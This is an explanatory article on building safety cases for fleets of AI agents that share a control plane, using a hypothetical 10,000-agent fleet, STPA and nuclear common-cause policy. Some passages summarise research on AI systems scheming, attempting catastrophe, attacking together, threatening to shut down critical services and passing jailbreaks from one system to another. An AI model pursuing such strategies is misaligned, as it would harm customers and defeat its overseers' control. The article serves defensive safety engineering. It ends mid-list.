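# Fleet-level safety cases for AI instances that share one control plane

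## What a safety case is, and what a fleet of AI instances shares

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and armed forces have relied on safety cases for decades, and AI developers began to adopt them around 2024. An AI safety case usually covers one model or one machine. But many AI systems run as thousands of copies that get their updates, permissions and supervision from one control plane, so a single fault there can reach every copy. A fleet-level safety case must also cover such shared faults.

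### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three main parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that connects the two and states why the evidence supports the claim. All three apply within a context, which includes the version of the system, the job it does and the surroundings it works in.

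Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, to maintain its customers' code. Every command the agent issues goes to a permission gateway, a program that allows or refuses it. A very small safety case might then read:

- Claim: the agent cannot delete a customer's live database.
- Argument: the agent can reach the database only through the permission gateway, and the gateway refuses every deletion command.
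- Evidence: a network map that shows no other route to the database, and a test log in which the gateway refused all 2,000 deletion commands that testers sent.

The context is this version of the gateway and these customers' databases. If either changes, someone has to check the claim again.

The argument, the middle line, is the easiest to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published framework on AI and cyberattacks that links evidence directly to a claim, with no argument in between. Without the argument, a reader cannot see what the evidence depends on. In the example, 2,000 refusals are very weak evidence if the agent also holds a password that gets it past the gateway.

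A full case repeats this pattern at several levels, with a top claim that rests on narrower claims. Safety engineers usually draw it in one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses the three parts above. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses goals for claims, strategies for arguments and solutions for evidence, and has a separate symbol for context. Translating a case between the two mostly means relabelling its parts.

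### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases, in 1965. Other fields adopted them later, including defence, car-making, healthcare and high-rise building safety. Safety cases suit regulation in which the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that its own design meets it.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues argued for extending safety cases to the most capable AI models, for use in both companies' self-regulation and government rules. That year, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made safety cases a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

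Feakins and colleagues think much was lost when AI work adopted safety cases from safety engineering. They argue that most of this work produces a justification only at deployment, on the grounds that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing alarming. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is approved on the basis of decisions its engineers made throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm, and the bird-strike test is one step among many. A case written only at the end can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely endorses a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a related complaint that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk, from early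 development to retirement.

The dispute matters in practice to anyone who runs a fleet. Lee and colleagues observe that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice, so the application's owner cannot freeze the configuration that the safety case describes. The next update may make the case out of date unless it also covers how updates arrive.

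### Instances, fleets and control planes

An instance is one running copy of an AI system, such as a software agent or a driverless car. A fleet is all the instances that depend on the same control plane. The control plane is the shared systems that configure, update, authorise, monitor and stop the instances.

The term "control plane" comes from network routers. In a router, the data plane moves packets of data according to rules, and the control plane creates and distributes those rules. *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), applies the same division to cloud services. Launching a virtual server is a control-plane action, while the running server is part of the data plane. AWS deliberately keeps its data planes simple and considers control planes statistically more likely to fail because they have more moving parts. If the same is true of AI fleets, the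 part that every instance shares is also the part most likely to fail. It may not be fully true, because a working AI agent is much more complex than a router passing packets.

For agents, *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) assigns to the control plane the register of skills that agents may use, the versions of each policy and the state of each release. The instances handle requests and execute the accepted steps. This division is easy to blur in practice. If a developer loads every tool description into every request, an agent may treat a tool as still available after the operator has changed or withdrawn its release. A shared cache or a retry mechanism can also couple instances without appearing on a diagram of the control plane, which is a reason to trace the actual connections before trusting the diagram.

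*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the parts of a control plane for hundreds of agents: a registry of identities, a policy engine that evaluates actions as the agents run, dashboards, a quarantine that can suspend one agent or a whole class of them, and a store of records that links events across agents. Whoever controls these parts controls every agent's authority. The control plane also includes the supervision centre, which is the people and monitoring software that watch the fleet and answer its requests for help.

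Besides the control plane, instances usually share a model, and they often run on the same machines. The table lists the common shared components and how one fault in each can affect many instances.

| Shared component | How one fault reaches many instances |
|---|---|
| Model weights (the trained numbers that determine a model's behaviour) | Every copy has the same weakness, and the same input can trigger it |
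| Prompts and settings | One wrong instruction changes how every instance works |
| Update channel (the route for new models, prompts, settings and code) | A bad release arrives everywhere by the normal route |
| Credentials and permissions | One loose rule or stolen key opens the access of many instances |
| Monitoring | One blind spot hides the same misbehaviour throughout the fleet |
| Human supervisors | Many instances wait for the same few people |
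| Hosting (data centres, networks, cloud accounts) | One outage cuts off or halts every instance that runs there |

Robots and other AI systems with bodies are linked in further ways. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of their safety, lists shared maps, over-the-air updates and common middleware (the software layer between programs and the hardware or network beneath them) as ways an attack on one machine may spread to others. The survey leaves extending safety analysis from single machines to fleets for future research.

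In a hypothetical example, a company runs 10,000 software-maintenance agents of the kind in the database example. Each agent does 50 tasks a day, for a total of 500,000, and 40 human reviewers are on duty. The company has divided the agents into 20 cells of 500. A cell is a part of the fleet with its own copy of the control systems, designed to keep faults from spreading to other cells. But all 20 cells depend on the same model version, update channel, permission gateway and monitoring service, so a fault in any of these four can affect multiple cells.

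### Why safe instances do not add up to a safe fleet

Suppose the company writes the three-line database case for each of its 10,000 agents. All 10,000 arguments depend on the same gateway. If an engineer releases a gateway rule with a typo, that invalidates all of them at once, even though each accurately described one agent on the day of the test.

Failure rates measured on single instances don't show whether instances fail together. If each agent in a fleet of 10,000 does damage on one day in a thousand, the fleet could have about ten accidents every day, or none for years and then 10,000 at once. Tests of one agent would give the same figure in both cases. The company could probably repair ten damaged databases a day, but it could not repair 10,000.

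A thorough safety case for one agent could also examine the gateway and its updates, and it would then contain much of what a fleet-level case needs. But it would still judge the gateway by the loss to one customer rather than to all of them. A gateway error once in ten years may be tolerable if one customer loses a database, but not if every customer does.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness across whole economies. Applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields depend on a small number of models, most of them from the United States and China. A fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it and cause failures in several sectors at once. Fixing a model after deployment is difficult because the repair disrupts the services that depend on it. Buying from a second developer may help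 less than expected, since separately developed models appear to process information in similar ways and may share vulnerabilities. The report does not estimate how often such failures happen. The concern is stronger for a fleet, because its instances share prompts, permissions and an update channel as well as a model, while the applications in the report share at most a model.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two US Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, puts the argument in mathematical form. When a lender has enough unrelated borrowers, its average loss settles close to the expected loss. A fleet of agents on one model lacks that protection against a shared fault, because a bad model update or a jailbreak (an input that defeats a model's safety training) affects every agent at once. The paper proves that if such a shared shock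 exists, the average harm in the worst cases stays above the expected harm however large the fleet grows. The proof doesn't establish how likely or severe the shock is, and the paper is preliminary, with illustrative numbers, so an operator still has to estimate the risk for its own fleet.

Nagaraj and Lee also describe two ways problems can spread without a simultaneous fault. Agents that share tools or credentials can pass on a compromise, which can reach a large part of the fleet if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. Agents that read and follow each other's output can also come to make the same mistake. The paper shows that if agents follow each other more closely under stress, a shared risk appears even when every agent runs a different model, so using different models is at best a partial remedy.

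A fleet can get into difficulty even when no instance fails. If all 10,000 agents meet a confusing change in a popular software library, each may correctly pause and ask a person for help. Each pause would count as a success in a safety case about one agent, but together they would leave the 40 reviewers with 250 requests each.

### Published cases and the five fleet claims

No complete safety case for an AI fleet appears to be public, though operators may hold some privately. In the nearest published AI case, Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining that case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found it unusually explicit by the standards of the field,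 but they could not determine two facts that a fleet-level case needs before it can start: whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails, and whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

The same review is also relevant to fleets because it disputes the DeepMind case's premise that an AI would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. Its counter-examples are the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and the Knight Capital trading loss of 2012. In both, an ordinary faulty update caused the damage without anyone needing to hide anything.

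Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, comes closer to the right scope because its safety case framework covers the whole enterprise, including off-board systems, people and processes as well as the vehicle. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and the claims beneath it are grouped under five headings: proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Aurora also reports that it has closed safety cases for several product releases, meaning that it found the evidence sufficient for every claim. The framework shows that a company can include its control systems and staff in a safety case, but it has no separate heading for the failure of many trucks from one cause.

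For want of a published model, the method set out here draws on work on AI safety cases and on the experience of other industries. It places five claims under the top claim that the fleet is acceptably safe, one for each of the main ways in which a shared control plane can do harm:

- The update claim: a bad update cannot reach the whole fleet before the operator detects the harm and halts the release.
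- The outage claim: the instances remain safe when the control plane, or a part of it, stops working.
- The supervision claim: the supervision centre keeps up when many instances need help at the same time.
- The intrusion claim: an attacker who breaks into one part of the system cannot command the whole fleet.
- The stopping claim: the operator can stop the fleet in time to prevent an unacceptable loss, and the stop does not itself cause one.

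## Setting the scope: shared dependencies and unacceptable losses

All five fleet claims depend on what counts as the fleet and what counts as an unacceptable loss, so the operator has to settle both before it gathers evidence. It first defines the fleet's boundary. Then it lists every component that instances share, records who owns each one and who can change it, and asks what happens to the fleet if that component stops, gives wrong output, runs slowly or is taken over by an attacker. With this inventory, the operator names the losses it will not accept and works out how the control plane could cause them.

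### Where the fleet ends

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, advises drawing a system's boundary around the parts its designers have some control over. The designers of a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind. By the same rule, an AI fleet's boundary includes the agents' access to a customer's database but not the database itself.

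How much an operator controls also depends on whose agents its own agents deal with. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that all the interacting agents share:

- Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent.
- Federated governance: several organisations run agents under agreed rules, such as those of a marketplace, and each controls only its own.
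- Open environments: agents deal with unknown agents on public infrastructure, and nobody has authority over them all.

Under singular governance, an operator can try to support all five fleet claims from its own evidence. Under federated governance, it can claim that its own instances stop on command, but for other organisations' instances it can only cite the agreement, which is evidence of little more than a promise. It also can't undo an action on its own once that action has bound another organisation, and it can't tell whether the other agents run on the same commercial model as its own unless the agreement requires disclosure. In an open environment, it can claim at most that its own instances stay within safe limits whatever the other agents do.

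An organisation can easily overestimate how much it controls. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers leaves the singular tier as soon as a customer sends an AI agent instead. They still count a vendor-run model as singular governance, because the vendor and the organisation are jointly deploying one agent. This is a reasonable rule about authority, but a safety case needs more caution because the vendor may be able to change the model without asking the organisation. The inventory therefore lists the vendor's model in its own row.

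### The example fleet

The invented company's 10,000 agents update software libraries, repair failing tests and apply changes to databases. The work runs evenly around the clock, so the fleet's 500,000 daily tasks come to about 350 a minute. Each of the 20 cells serves its own group of customers, but all the cells share one model, which an outside vendor hosts. The 40 human reviewers see only the tasks that an agent or the monitoring service refers to them.

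The fleet starts in the singular tier because the company governs all 10,000 agents. It leaves that tier if a customer's coding agents also work on the same code. The company could forbid this as a condition of the safety case, or it could limit the stopping claim to its own agents and state that a customer's agents may keep building on a faulty change after the fleet has stopped.

### The dependency inventory

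The inventory of shared dependencies should start from network logs, the list of active credentials and suppliers' invoices, which show what the fleet actually uses, rather than from an architecture diagram, which shows what the designers intended. The people who can change a component often outnumber those who own it, so the inventory should name both. Slowness needs its own column because a slow component can pass every health check. If a gateway takes 30 seconds to answer, for example, agents may time out halfway through a database change.

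| Shared component | Owner; who can change it | If it stops | If its output is wrong | If it is slow | If an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Vendor; vendor's engineers | All agents halt mid-task | All agents make the same mistake | Retries add to the load | Attacker steers every agent's work |
| Update channel | Release team; release engineers | No repair or rollback reaches the agents | A bad release reaches every cell | Cells run different versions | Attacker installs new instructions everywhere |
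| Permission gateway | Security team; security and on-call engineers | Agents wait, or act unchecked | Gateway allows destructive commands or blocks safe ones | Changes break off halfway | Attacker approves any command |
| Monitoring service | Operations team; operations engineers | Agents act unwatched | Harm looks normal, or false alarms swamp reviewers | Alarms arrive after the harm | Attacker hides the damage |
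| Human reviewers | Support manager; shift leaders | Paused tasks wait | Reviewers approve harmful changes | The queue grows | A stolen account approves harmful changes |
| Staff login service | Outside supplier; supplier and IT staff | Nobody can sign in to halt the fleet | The right people are locked out | Staff lose minutes in an emergency | Attacker signs in as any employee |

Filling in the cells exposes design decisions. If the gateway stops, for instance, the agents either wait, which can halt the whole fleet, or carry on without permission checks, which removes the fleet's main safeguard. The company has to know which its software does, and switching off a test gateway is a more reliable way to find out than reading the documentation.

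### Dependencies that hide until an outage

The login service is the dependency an operator is most likely to miss, because no agent uses it and it matters only when staff need to get in and repair something. On June 12, 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, blocked three ways of logging in to its dashboard because the service behind each one had failed (Cloudflare, 2025). Password logins needed Turnstile, a tool that checks whether a visitor is human. Google sign-in needed a data store called KV, and company single sign-on needed an access service. Only the programming interface, which let customers send commands without the dashboard, kept working.

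A list that only counted the three login routes would have wrongly suggested ample redundancy. The dependency on Turnstile caused harm again five months later, in the outage of November 18. The dashboard mostly worked, but Cloudflare reports that most users couldn't log in because the login page needed Turnstile. Cloudflare then announced a programme that included removing circular dependencies and changing its "break glass" procedures, which are emergency routes around normal controls. In 2026 Cloudflare declared the work complete and said it had added measures to stop the old problems from returning.

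An operator can look for such loops by listing each recovery step and what it needs. To halt the example fleet, an engineer might need the login service, an office network, a chat channel for a colleague's approval, and the update channel to deliver the command. If the update channel has failed, the plan is circular. The operator then needs a way to halt the fleet without it, such as cutting off the agents' network access or revoking their credentials, and needs to rehearse that method with the update channel switched off.

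### Four fleet losses

A fleet-level case has to rule out four losses:

- Mass wrong action: many instances act wrongly at once.
- Mass stoppage: many instances stop at once.
- Loss of supervision: instances keep acting while nobody can watch or correct them.
- Hostile command: an attacker directs the fleet.

"Many" needs to be defined as a number so that claims can be tested against it. For the example fleet, it means more than 500 agents, the size of one cell, because the company built the cells to keep a fault within that limit. The definition of a loss of supervision also needs a time limit, because a ten-second monitoring gap is very different from a ten-hour one.

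Losing supervision can count as a loss in itself, even though it hurts nobody directly, because the *STPA Handbook* allows any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable to count as one. The company also has a practical reason to count it. If it waited for visible damage, a monitoring service that had failed for a week would pass as a success whenever the agents happened to behave.

### STPA, step by step

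System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding the ways a system's controls could lead to a loss. The underlying theory, which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed in the early 2000s, treats accidents as failures of control that can happen even when every component does what its designers specified. This fits a fleet well, because an update channel can work as specified and still deliver a bad release to 10,000 agents.

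The analysis begins with the losses and the hazards behind them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. A typo in a gateway rule is therefore a cause rather than a hazard. One hazard for the example fleet is that agents change customers' systems faster than the company can detect and halt harmful changes. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that the company must be able to detect and halt harmful changes before they add up to a fleet loss. The handbook suggests listing at most seven to ten hazards, since a longer list is hard to review.

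In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. Each controller, whether a person or a program, acts on its information about what it controls, and feedback keeps that information accurate. In a fleet, one command may reach 10,000 instances, but their feedback often comes back as a single average, which can hide large local failures. If every task in one cell of the example fleet fails, the fleet-wide success rate falls by only about five percentage points.

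The third step is to identify when each command would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action and say the list is provably complete. The table shows their example, an aircraft's automatic brakes, next to a halt command for the example fleet.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Automatic brakes | Halt command |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No braking on landing | No halt while agents delete databases |
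| Given when it does harm | Braking during a normal takeoff | A halt while agents are midway through database changes |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Braking too long after touchdown | A halt after the bad release has reached every cell |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Brakes release before the aircraft has slowed enough | The halt expires before engineers have removed the bad release |

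The analyst writes down an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies the method to AI, suggests that actions with the wrong timing or duration could be especially hard to prevent, because people and AI systems can act at very different speeds.

Finally, the analyst works out causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might issue an unsafe command or why a correct command might never take effect. To cover attacks, the analyst also asks how an adversary could forge, alter or block each command and each piece of feedback.

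An outage at Google in 2021 shows why feedback needs as much attention as commands. Google's engineers describe it in an article for USENIX, a computing association. An automatic "rightsizer" reduced the computing quota of any internal service that used less than its share. It received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a quota well below what the service needed. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could object, but sent no notice that it was pending. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. A waiting period in an AI fleet's update channel would be equally useless if no one were notified of pending updates.

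The engineers also report that STPA has found hundreds of scenarios in other Google systems before they caused outages, and that each analysis took some engineer-weeks. The article doesn't compare STPA with other methods, so we don't know how many of those scenarios a conventional review would have caught. The reported effort does suggest that a company running thousands of agents could spare the time for an analysis.

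### The method applied inside an AI developer

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent working inside a generic AI developer, which they pieced together from public documents. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Their STPA analysis started from six losses and eight hazards. They used a language model to help generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they grouped into about 30 types.

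Several of these involve no broken part. A safety team may order a shutdown too late because approval takes too long or the warning sat in a queue. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI has reported a 30-minute review delay in monitoring its internal coding agents. With the same delay, the example fleet would complete about 10,400 tasks before a reviewer looked at the first suspicious one.

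A second method, which checks whether a plan of operations is complete, revealed gaps in who is responsible for what. The public documents describe access controls, command filters and sandboxes (restricted environments for running code), but don't specify who writes the policies these tools enforce. They also name someone who can expand a deployment early, but nobody with the matching power to shrink it.

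The third method is to look for hazards that arise in ordinary work. A single set of policies and permissions shapes the agent, its developers, the code review and the monitoring. Under pressure to be productive, staff may grant more exceptions and delete alarms that never seem to catch anything, until all the safeguards have weakened together. Deploying a new model can also weaken the safeguards immediately if the monitoring is still suited to the old one.

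The paper doesn't rank these candidate hazards or show that they occur. Its authors had no operational data, and they note that a name missing from public documents may exist inside the company. They modelled a single agent and codebase, so they didn't examine how a fault spreads across cells. An operator can check most of the findings directly against its own records. For the example fleet, that means adding to the inventory the names of the person who writes the gateway's rules and the person who may reduce the number of agents at work without waiting for approval.

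## Stating the top claim and arranging the argument

Once the operator has defined the four fleet losses, it can write the top claim. A reviewer needs to know what would make that claim false, so "The fleet is acceptably safe" is too vague without an exact scope and numbers.

### A top claim that could turn out to be false

The company with the 10,000 maintenance agents might first write, "Our agents are safe, reliable and monitored around the clock." This claim doesn't specify which agents and which work it covers, how much damage would count as unsafe, or when it expires. If an update wiped out 300 databases, the company could still insist that its agents were safe on the whole.

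Safety engineers avoid this by writing requirements with numbers. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a satellite that detects wildfires. The alert system has to locate a fire to within 200 metres, inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting, and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures. It must not raise false alarms more often than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

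The top claim about an AI fleet also needs a time limit. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) expect a safety case to show that the chance of a catastrophe during a "deployment window" is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. Extending the window requires a reassessment. They also recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes.

A usable top claim for the example fleet might read:

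> For twelve months after approval, the chance of each fleet loss stays within the limit in the table. This claim applies only while the company's 10,000 agents maintain the code of customers who run no agents of their own on that code, and while every change to the fleet goes through the approved release process.

| Fleet loss | What counts | Highest acceptable chance in the year |
|---|---|---|
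| Mass wrong action | One cause leads more than 500 agents to make harmful changes | 1% |
| Mass stoppage | More than 500 agents stop work for over four hours | 10% |
| Loss of supervision | More than 500 agents keep working for over ten minutes while nobody can watch or correct them | 10% |
| Hostile command | An attacker directs more than 500 agents | 1% |

The percentages are invented, and a real company would have to justify its own. The company in this example accepts a higher chance of a stoppage than of a damaged database because most customers recover more easily from a delay. Its limits are looser than Clymer and colleagues' 0.1% because their figure is for catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. If the customers included hospitals, 1% would probably be too high.

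The people who bear the risk may also disagree with the company about the limits. Habli and colleagues put an ethical argument above the engineering one, which has to show that benefits and remaining risks are distributed fairly among everyone affected. The company benefits from fast updates and its customers from cheap maintenance, but the people whose records are in those customers' databases may bear risk without benefiting.

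The claim refers to a release process instead of a model version so that it still applies after the next update. But if the vendor changed the model without notice and the agents then did mass damage, the company could reply that its claim never covered such a change. The template from Habli and colleagues closes this loophole by requiring an argument that the system is sufficiently safe outside its defined operating context as well as inside it. For this fleet, the company needs evidence that it would notice an unannounced model change and could limit the harm.

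Watching the fleet is not enough to confirm the 1% limits, because a fleet with a 20% yearly chance of disaster would still get through four years out of five without one. The company therefore has to support the top claim with narrower claims it can test, and decide how to arrange them.

### Adding up single-agent cases, or writing one case for everything

The easiest arrangement is to write a safety case for one agent, which the company may already have, and use it to calculate the risk for the fleet. If each of *n* agents has an independent chance *p* of causing an unacceptable outcome, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a million and *n* at 10,000, this is about 1%. The calculation is reasonable for harms that are independent across agents, such as an agent misreading one customer's unusual code.

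Clymer and colleagues call this formula naive. One of their reasons is that developers learn from failed attempts. Suppose a developer withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one trying to cause a catastrophe. Once such attempts begin, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is roughly:

P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

If the developer catches 45% of attempts, 5% succeed and the rest fail without being caught, the risk is 10%, however many systems are running. The formula treats attempts as independent, but Clymer and colleagues warn that a system may learn from an attempt that nobody catches. It also assumes that attempts come one at a time, but a bad update could make 10,000 agents fail before anyone reacts to the first failure.

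A single argument for the whole fleet can deal with this. One team can follow a fault from the update channel through the gateway to the reviewers, and no dependency gets lost between documents. For a small fleet that rarely changes, this may well be the best choice, but a single argument is hard to maintain when the system changes often. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) reports that the Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of aerospace companies, found that recertifying an aircraft system after a change often costs about as much as the original certification, or more. An operator that changes its prompts every week could not keep such an argument up to date.

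### Modular cases and their contracts

The third arrangement gives each shared component its own safety case and uses a contract to record what the other components may rely on. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, developed this approach for aircraft in which many applications share computers. Each part of the case, called a module, has an interface that lists the claims it supports, its evidence and context, and the claims it needs from other modules. When one module supports a claim that another needs, the teams responsible record the match in a contract. A team can then rewrite its module without affecting the others, provided the module still meets the contract.

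Kelly also advises that a contract should state the least that the other side can accept, since demanding the ideal rules out workable solutions. It should describe results instead of mechanisms and avoid narrowing the context unnecessarily. For example, if one module assumes a temperature of 10–20°C and another assumes 20–30°C, the two are incompatible even if each is sound.

For the example fleet's permission gateway, a contract might look like this:

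| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | The gateway refuses every command to delete a customer's database, and any command it cannot check within two seconds |
| Conditions | Agents have no other route to the databases; the release team tries each new rule on one cell first |
| Limits | The database products in the test log, at up to 1,000 commands a second |
| Who relies on it | The authors of the single-agent case and of the update and intrusion claims |
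| What ends it | A new database product, or any exception for an agent |

The consortium tried contract tables of this kind in an industrial case study and found them hard to use. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, explains that a table has no place for the reasons why one claim supports another, and proposes writing each contract as a small argument instead. For example, someone might want to rely on the gateway contract to rule out data loss, but an agent could also destroy a database by overwriting every row, and the gateway might let that through. An author who had to justify the step from "no deletions" to "no data loss" would be more likely to notice the gap.

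Limits stated lower in the argument can also be left out higher up. In the consortium's example, one module depends on an assurance that applications can't communicate in unintended ways, and another contains a claim that the computer keeps them in separate partitions. A note lower down restricts the evidence to two partitions. Unless the contract between the modules repeats that note, the team relying on the claim will assume the protection applies everywhere.

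Modular cases add their own costs, and there is little evidence that they save money. The consortium wrote one for an aircraft's mission computer software, alongside a conventional case so that the aircraft project didn't depend on the modular one. The trial showed that engineers could build a modular case. Making changes cheaper was still a goal, and the consortium hadn't finished its method for doing so.

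An AI fleet may gain less from a modular safety case than an aircraft does. Kelly suggests imagining likely changes and counting the modules each would affect. Rewriting one application may affect a single module, while changing how the computer manages memory can affect all of them, because it opens new ways for applications to interfere with one another. A new model resembles the memory change because it may alter the commands agents send, how often they ask for help and which attacks work on them, so nearly every contract needs to be rechecked. Modularity saves work on smaller changes, such as a new dashboard or an extra shift of reviewers.

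The vendor may also refuse to sign a contract about its model. The company then has to rely on components it controls and assume that the model can misbehave in any cell.

### An argument about the whole

A fleet-level case needs more than a full set of sound modules. In the aircraft trial, modules about physical parts often contained only guarantees about how the part behaves, with no safety claim. Engineers formed the safety argument when they joined the modules. Kelly therefore gives interactions between applications their own module.

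Clymer and colleagues build a similar step into their method for AI. They start from the "macrosystem", which can include millions of model instances, the people who review flagged outputs and the rules for changing the deployment. The developer specifies unacceptable outcomes, justifies its assumptions about the setting and divides the macrosystem into subsystems, such as one agent and the program that monitors it. It then assesses what each subsystem could do alone and, after that, what they could do together. For the joint assessment, it identifies strategies that work better for many systems than for one, estimates whether the systems are capable of them and predicts whether they would try.

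One such strategy is for many systems to attack at once, leaving developers no time to tighten controls. Another is to threaten to shut down services that society depends on. Clymer and colleagues also consider a jailbreak that spreads from one AI system to the next. A developer could respond by arguing that users can't refine jailbreaks by trial and error, that the systems don't share the same weakness, that monitoring restricts what they pass on, or that staff can quarantine infected systems in time. The argument that systems don't share the same weakness doesn't hold for the example fleet, because all its agents run the same model.

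These threats come from the AI systems' own behaviour. A fleet operator also has to account for faults in the control plane, which can make well-behaved agents do harm together.

The BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") helps show where such faults belong in a safety case. Its ethical argument rests on an argument about the whole system, which rests on separate arguments for general-purpose models and for models trained for one purpose. Shared gateways, monitoring and human oversight belong in the system argument. Habli and colleagues point out that a good monitor can reduce what engineers have to prove about the AI model. In a drone, for instance, a monitor can block sudden changes of direction before they reach the propellers. The same reasoning applies to a permission gateway, but 10,000 agents then depend on one gateway, and engineers have to prove more about it.

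### A precedent from nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has dealt with a similar problem since the early 1990s. Nuclear plants have redundant protection systems so that if one fails, another still works. But if they all run the same software, one programming error can disable them all at once. The NRC staff paper *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) notes that digital systems increase reliability but introduce this new kind of failure.

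The Commission approved a revised policy in May 2023, which Veil (2023) passed on to NRC staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. Each of the policy's four points has a counterpart for a fleet.

| What a nuclear applicant must do | What a fleet operator could do |
|---|---|
| Assess whether the plant has enough layers of defence, and enough variety among them, to withstand shared digital faults | Assume a hidden defect in each row of the dependency inventory and list the defences that would remain |
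| Analyse each postulated common-cause failure | Trace what all 20 cells would do in each case |
| Show that it can reasonably prevent or mitigate the failure, or that the risk is low; otherwise provide a different means of protection that the same fault is unlikely to disable | Show that the loss stays within one cell, or add a safeguard that doesn't share the fault |
| Keep independent displays and manual controls in the main control room | Keep a status display and a stop control that need neither the update channel, the gateway, the monitoring service nor the usual login |

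The word "postulated" matters because, according to Dorman, there was too little experience to put a trustworthy probability on shared digital faults. For the most safety-significant systems, NRC staff would therefore not approve a numerical argument that good design had made such a fault unlikely. They preferred a bounding assessment, in which the applicant assumes a pessimistic probability and calculates how much risk the fault would add. AI operators have even less experience, so the company should likewise assume that it will release a bad update and show what would happen next.

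Under the NRC policy, the substitute protection may perform a different function from the original, and people may operate it by hand if they can act in time. A second gateway that reads the same rules file would make the same mistake as the first. Backups that no agent can reach do a different job from a gateway, but they would protect customers better than a second gateway would.

Shared faults can also trigger a safety function when it isn't needed, according to earlier NRC guidance. The operator therefore also has to analyse the case where a faulty monitoring service needlessly halts all 10,000 agents.

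The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, wanted applicants to be allowed to use risk estimates for the fourth point as well. The staff disagreed, because operators would need independent controls to run critical safety functions by hand if a shared fault disabled the digital system. The Commission's final text keeps the requirement but lets an applicant propose another approach if the plant's design is comparably safe. The precedent therefore supports a strong presumption in favour of independent controls, with room for exceptions.

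The comparison has limits. Plant operators can control reactor cooling by hand, but no crew could take over the work of 10,000 agents. Manual control of a fleet mostly means seeing what the agents are doing and stopping them.

### From four losses to five claims

The four losses are outcomes, and engineers can test and repair only their causes. The company therefore groups the loss scenarios from its STPA by how the control plane causes harm.

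| Loss | Main routes | Claims that address them |
|---|---|---|
| Mass wrong action | A bad release, a hidden defect, or harmful changes that overloaded reviewers approve | Update, supervision, stopping |
| Mass stoppage | An outage, a needless halt, or agents waiting for people | Outage, supervision, stopping |
| Loss of supervision | Failed monitoring, or more requests than staff can handle | Outage, supervision |
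| Hostile command | Stolen credentials or a captured control system | Intrusion, stopping |

The stopping claim appears in three rows because it covers failures that the other claims don't. For example, a fault that does nothing until a certain date can pass every stage of a careful rollout and then affect all 20 cells at once. The update claim gives no protection at that point, so the company has to be able to stop the agents.

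The complete argument for the example fleet then looks like this:

- Top claim: each fleet loss stays within its yearly limit.
  - Update claim: a bad release does not spread beyond one cell before staff detect the harm and halt it.
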